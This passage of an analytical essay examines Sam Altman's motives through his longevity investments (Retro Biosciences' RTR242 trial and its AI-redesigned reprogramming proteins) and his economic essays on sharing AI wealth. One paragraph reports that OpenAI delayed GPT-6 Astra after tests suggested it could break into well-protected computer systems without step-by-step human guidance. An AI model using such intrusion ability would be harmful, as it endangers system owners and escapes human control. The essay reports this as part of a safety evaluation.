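Retro began with three main approaches. One is to improve autophagy, the process by which cells break down and reuse their own waste. Much of this happens in lysosomes, small compartments that need to be acidic to work. With age, and especially in Alzheimer's disease, lysosomes lose acidity and damaged proteins build up. Retro's pill, RTR242, is meant to restore the acidity. Betts-LaCroix says it did this in mice with a version of Alzheimer's and did not make the lysosomes of healthy mice too acidic.

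Another approach is cell reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that a few proteins can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can then become almost any kind of cell. Retro wants to do this to a patient's own cells in the laboratory, grow them into new blood stem cells and put them back. "A 95-year-old person can start having zero-year-old blood," Betts-LaCroix said. Retro also hopes to replace microglia, the brain's immune cells, in a similar way. For tissues that doctors cannot remove and regrow, such as the inner ear, it is studying a shorter treatment that would make cells younger without turning them into stem cells. Badly controlled reprogramming has caused tumours in mice, and Retro's reprogramming work has not reached patients.

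The plasma work that first attracted Altman has become less prominent. Ye still lists it, but Retro Biosciences' own summary, *Next Phase* (2026), does not. By 2025, three of the company's four main programmes were on reprogramming, according to *Joe Betts-Lacroix on Retro Bio and Its Recent AI Advancement*.

### What OpenAI's model did for Retro

OpenAI has helped with the reprogramming. Yamanaka's proteins usually convert fewer than 0.1 per cent of treated cells, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a small language model that the company trained mostly on protein sequences and used to redesign two of the four proteins, SOX2 and KLF4.

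Retro's scientists tested the designs on human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30 per cent of the new SOX2 versions switched on stem-cell markers better than the natural protein did, compared with under 10 per cent in a typical search. This was surprising because the model had changed, on average, over 100 of the protein's 317 building blocks, while earlier researchers had altered only a few. For KLF4, the success rate was close to 50 per cent. The best combinations raised the markers more than fiftyfold.

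The natural proteins barely work, so "fifty times" better can still be modest. More than 30 per cent of cells from three donors over 50 began to show key markers within seven days. OpenAI also tested whether the new proteins help cells repair broken DNA, which is more closely related to ageing. Treated cells had less damage, but the company reports a statistically significant advantage over Yamanaka's originals for only one of two redesigned versions, with a p-value of 0.04. If the two worked equally well, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about once in 25 tries.

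All of this happened in laboratory dishes. The most direct use of these results is to make replacement cells outside the body more quickly, which would help Retro's blood and brain programmes. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can rejuvenate a living person. OpenAI discloses in a note at the end that Altman is an investor in Retro. His investment raises the same conflict of interest as Merge Labs.

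### The first trial and the new money

Retro gave RTR242 to its first eight human subjects in December 2025, in Adelaide, Australia. They are healthy volunteers, according to Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial*, although STAT's *Longevity startup Retro Biosciences says latest fundraising values it at $1.8 billion* gives the impression that they have Alzheimer's disease. The trial's first part has five groups, each with six people taking a single dose of between 50 and 800 milligrams and two taking a placebo, according to Lifespan.io's company entry, *Retro Biosciences*. Its main purpose is to test whether the pill is safe. It can't show whether RTR242 treats Alzheimer's, let alone whether it adds healthy years.

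In May 2026 Betts-LaCroix said the trial was going "super good", with no side effects serious enough to limit the dose, and that he expected to release data around August. On 25 August, Cure's *The Longevity Biotech Readouts to Watch Through 2027* (2026) listed the drug as still in its first trial and gave no results. None seem to have appeared by early December. Delays of a few months are common and need not mean bad news.

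Retro has always needed money from other investors as well as Altman. Ye notes that Ding has said Altman can't pay for the whole process, and that only about 8 per cent of drugs that enter human trials win approval. In January 2025 Retro was trying to raise $1 billion, some of it from Altman. In May 2026 it announced the first part of a new round, led by 4P Capital, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money. Cure's *Longevity Biotech Funding Tracker 2026* (2026) lists the amount raised as undisclosed. Altman's share of the company is not public either, but he has probably made a large profit on paper.

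### What the two payments say about motive

Altman's investment in Retro is 18,000 times his deposit with Nectome. The difference is a poor measure of how much he cares about each, because the payments are for different things and the larger one has several ordinary explanations.

Retro could make Altman richer, and he talks about the surprising experiments that drew him to the field as an investor would talk about an opportunity. If everything works, he and everyone else who can obtain the treatments will gain some healthy years, but they will still die. In the same year, he also invested about twice as much in Helion, and cheap fusion power wouldn't extend his life. Together, the two investments seem to reflect a habit of backing hard technologies that are unlikely to succeed.

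Still, few people seeking only a profit would put a third of their available cash into a company with no drug in trials. Altman also didn't use the investment to promote himself, since the public learned of it two years later. He reportedly takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people believe slows ageing. It is reasonable to conclude that he wants a longer, healthier life, as most people do, and religion isn't needed to explain that wish.

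The deposit is much better evidence of what Altman believes about death, because when he made it public he said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded." His 2016 remark that he would love to be uploaded shows that he also wanted this to happen. But the deposit is poor evidence of how strongly he holds the belief, since he risked almost nothing by making it and may have done so partly as a favour to a startup he was backing.

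In March 2018 Nectome had raised only $1 million in total. Altman could have multiplied its budget many times over with a small part of what he later put into Retro, but there is no report that he did. This may be more telling than what he did pay for, because someone desperate to survive death through brain preservation would surely have done more for the company working on it.

One objection to this argument is that Altman might expect superintelligence to solve uploading, in which case his work at OpenAI would do more for his survival than any payment to Nectome. His spending neither supports nor rules out this possibility, so evidence for it would have to come from what he has said about OpenAI's purpose.

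## What do Altman's economic essays promise, and what do they leave out?

Altman's fullest public accounts of what AI is for are three essays, from 2021, 2024 and 2025. In all of them he promises new discoveries and wealth that everyone shares. He never mentions uploading in them, and he mentions the merge only in the last. He gives a detailed plan for sharing the wealth in the 2021 essay, but makes larger promises in the later two without a plan. OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026 and proposed a public fund, but didn't say who would pay for it.

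### "Moore's Law for Everything"

Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at the same rate.

Altman reasons that labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain. If software and robots do the work, the price of many kinds of labour falls toward zero, and the price of goods follows. Robots could build a house from materials found on the site, using solar power, for little more than the cost of renting the robots. But most people live on wages. When labour is worth little, income goes to the owners of companies and land, and without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". An income tax would do little about this because it falls mainly on wages,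 so Altman wanted to tax companies and land.

The house in Altman's example stands "on land you already own", which is a large assumption. Nobody can make more land in a city center, and Altman expected land to double in value within a decade. Cheap robots would help a tenant in an expensive city much less than someone who owns an empty plot.

The taxes would go into an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all citizens over 18. Altman took the land tax from Henry George, a nineteenth-century economist who argued that land gains value mostly from what other people do around it. He estimated the payment ten years ahead as follows.

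| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Annual tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| For each of 250 million adults | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

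Altman puts the result at about $13,500. Without the doubling, it would be $6,800. His estimate is also slightly high, because he counts the value of all US companies even though small ones would be exempt from the tax. And he wanted the full rate to apply only once the economy had grown by 50 per cent. Growth of that size had last taken 13 years, so the full payment could arrive within ten years only if growth sped up.

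If prices stayed the same, $13,600 would be close to the official US poverty line for a single person in 2021. If everything halved in price every two years, $13,600 would buy as much after ten years as about $435,000 did at the start. How generous the plan is therefore depends far more on Altman's price forecast than on the taxes he proposes. Five years later, housing, education and food have seen no such fall in price.

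### What the economists said

GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) records a seminar where Altman discussed the plan with William Gale, a tax expert at the Brookings Institution. Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner, and agreed that the income tax increasingly falls on labour. He was less sure that all prices would fall, because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts become relatively more expensive. Healthcare and education have a similar problem because they involve so much human contact.

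Altman predicts AI doctors and teachers, which would be one answer. But at the same seminar he said that many future jobs would exist because people want a connection with another human. The services those jobs provide would stay expensive.

Gale's main worry was that people could avoid a tax on companies and land by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that this matters little, because a yacht doesn't grow in value or produce more wealth. He had chosen to tax companies because share prices are easy to observe, and he thought a wealth tax on individuals would be too hard to run. To stop companies from moving abroad, he would tax them according to the share of their revenue that comes from America. He hoped all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United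 States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

In the essay, Altman had pointed out a more awkward problem. A tax on market value gives a company a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, because payouts lower the company's value. The tax would also steadily dilute existing owners, whose stake would shrink to about 78 per cent of its original size after ten years.

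Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low rates and broad tax bases, doubt that AI calls for any new taxes. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), they point out that labour-saving machines transformed work over the last century while the split of income between workers and owners stayed roughly stable. They also argue that special help for people displaced by AI would fail, as help for people displaced by trade did, because it is hard to prove why someone lost a job.

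These objections were not made about Altman's fund, and they apply to it only partly. He would tax large companies of every kind and pay every adult, so nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. The historical objection is stronger, but Altman claims that AI will break the pattern by replacing mental as well as physical labor. If he is wrong, the fund would still spread ownership, but the case for it would be much less urgent.

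At the seminar, Altman advised the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said that "my economic and policy predictions are probably bad". That assessment has been fair so far. In 2021 he predicted that within five years software would read legal documents and give medical advice, and it now does both. He expected AI companions in the following decade, and they arrived early.

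### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman's next long essay, *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, September 2024), does not mention taxes. He explains his optimism by saying that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, "got predictably better with scale". Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase, so developers can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

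The curve doesn't show when better prediction turns into the ability to discover a law of physics. Altman fills this gap by claiming that the algorithm learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data. In 2022 he told the GovAI seminar that current techniques would not scale without new ideas. By 2024 he was confident that "we will solve the remaining problems", and AI's progress since then has supported his view more than his critics' views.

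Altman thought superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032, and that anything short of 10,000 days, or early 2052, might count as a few thousand. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026. Such a wide range would make the forecast difficult to prove wrong.

Altman promised every person a team of virtual experts and every child a tutor, and later a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. To keep AI from becoming "mostly a tool for rich people", he wanted more chips, data centres and power plants. In 2021 he had proposed giving people part of the companies, but now he proposed giving them cheap access to AI. Someone who has lost a job can learn a great deal from a free tutor, but it doesn't replace their income. Altman worried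 less about this than he had in 2021, because he now thought most jobs would change slowly.

Siegler thinks Altman was using the essay to appeal to governments, just before their annual debate at the United Nations, for the energy and other resources that money alone couldn't secure. This is more convincing than many readers' view that the essay was a pitch to investors. The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that view because OpenAI had more willing investors than it needed and was asking for at least $250 million from each. Altman does ask in the essay for what OpenAI needed, as Karpf's account of AI as a sales story would predict.

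### "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy have always been the two main limits on human progress, and that both would become abundant in the 2030s. He describes several processes that reinforce themselves. AI helps researchers build better AI, and might let them do ten years of work in one. The money AI earns pays for more data centres. Eventually robots build more robots and data centres, and the cost of intelligence falls close to that of the electricity it uses.

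Progress takes more than ideas, however. A drug still needs months or years of human trials, as Retro Biosciences has found, and people can object to a new power plant even if an AI designed it well. Altman's list of requirements mentions "good governance" only in parentheses, though it may be the hardest one to meet.

His prediction that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" came true, as AI systems have proved theorems this year that mathematicians had been unable to prove. In August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman told TIME that he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. TIME had watched 16 AI agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem. Altman also expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that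 it would call AGI. His next prediction, for 2027, is of robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Altman is blunter about work in this essay than in the one before. He expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He expects a new social contract to emerge gradually over decades, but he doesn't say what it would contain or mention the American Equity Fund.

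Altman instead offers a two-step plan. First, developers should solve alignment, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failed alignment is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but bad at serving their lasting interests. Then the world should make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

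The order matters because a company can't easily take back a dangerous system once everyone has it. OpenAI followed something like this order with Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company delayed the model for extra safety tests after finding that it might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. But the plan doesn't cover what to do if alignment takes much longer than building superintelligence, or who would decide that the first step was finished.

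### The wealth fund returns without its tax

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper published in April 2026, describes its 20 proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company's policy and research teams developed it, so it isn't simply Altman's view, though OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* advertised a talk by him about it on the day of release. The proposals include moving taxes from wages toward capital, passing savings from AI on to workers as better pay or shorter hours, and treating access to AI as essential infrastructure.

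The paper also proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. Fortune (2026) described the fund as "seeded in part by AI companies themselves". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a weaker passage, which says that governments and AI companies should work out together "how to best seed the Fund". Gardels points to the tax Altman proposed in 2021 as a way to finance it, but the paper gives no rate, size or source of money, as the Progress wiki's machine-written summary, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), notes.

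Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* values OpenAI at $852 billion. At the 2.5 per cent rate in Altman's old formula, the company would owe about $21 billion in shares every year, but that is only about $85 for each American adult. A fund that relied on a few AI companies would therefore pay very little at that rate. Altman could originally promise thousands of dollars because his formula taxed most of the country's corporate wealth and all its private land.

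Altman also wants AI to be cheap, which makes the sums harder. At a BlackRock summit in March 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" and make it "too cheap to meter", according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. If competition pushes the price of AI close to the cost of electricity, the companies that sell it may earn little, which would make their shares worth less to the public. Someone at the 2022 seminar raised a similar problem, asking whether a fully automated company would still charge for its products. Altman replied briefly that people would pay extra for status, exclusivity and beautiful engineering. Land would keep its value either way, so it is odd that the land tax has disappeared.

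Critics attacked the 2026 paper from opposite sides. Tech Policy Press objected that OpenAI was asking governments to pay for its expansion, for instance by subsidising access to AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's free-market response, *Welcome to the Machine*, warned against entangling business with government and noted that alarm can benefit dominant firms. In its defence, OpenAI admits in the paper that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", and it suggests higher taxes on companies and investors. But the proposal costs OpenAI nothing until the company names an amount it would contribute.

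### Where the merge comes in

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | It "happens slowly"; some people will "plug in" |
| Uploading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Death | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "People still die of disease" |
| Disease | AI doctors diagnose better than humans | Better healthcare | AI may develop cures |
| Space | Not mentioned | A colony, eventually | Colonisation, perhaps by about 2035 |
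| Work | Most labour loses its price; new jobs appear | Most jobs change slowly | Whole classes of jobs go |
| Wealth | Shares and cash for every adult | "Massive prosperity", through cheap computing | A richer world and an unspecified social contract |

The 2025 essay combines Altman's two ways of talking about AI. After imagining a breakthrough in brain-computer interfaces, he writes that many people will live much as before but that some will probably decide to "plug in". In context, this means connecting a brain to a computer and doesn't imply leaving the body. The remark about death appears in a list of things AI hasn't yet changed, and it concerns disease, not mortality itself.

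The merge also has a smaller part than it had in 2017, when Altman presented it as the best way to avoid a conflict between humans and machines. In 2025 he relies on alignment to avoid that conflict. People may choose or decline to merge, and his plan would be the same if everyone declined.

The economic argument in the three essays doesn't depend on their references to merging and space. Cheaper goods, better medicine and a share of the profits are good even for people who expect to die at 85, so a reader who finds uploading absurd can still accept the argument.

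The economic case is weaker for superintelligence than for AI in general. Much of what Altman promises, such as tutors, medical advice and cheaper services, might come from systems no more capable than today's. Building more capable ones brings risks that he takes seriously, and extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have. He concedes that there are "plenty of miserable rich people". To justify the risk, he needs either a larger benefit or a reason why nobody can stop. The hope of transcendence would be such a benefit, but so would cures for most diseases. He also offered the second justification in 2021, when he called the revolution "unstoppable".

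Altman knows that the public isn't convinced. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits. In the TIME interview that month he said that "people are pretty negative on AI", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). He evidently regards the benefits as a message the industry has to get across, though he may also believe in them.

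Altman may also give the economic argument less attention than his essays suggest. At the 2022 seminar, when someone asked whether it matters who develops AI first, he said that he spent about ten times as much time on that question as on economics. According to the GovAI transcript, when he was asked how people without jobs would feel that they were contributing to society, he described AGI as a mission that could unite humanity and "significantly impact the course of the universe".
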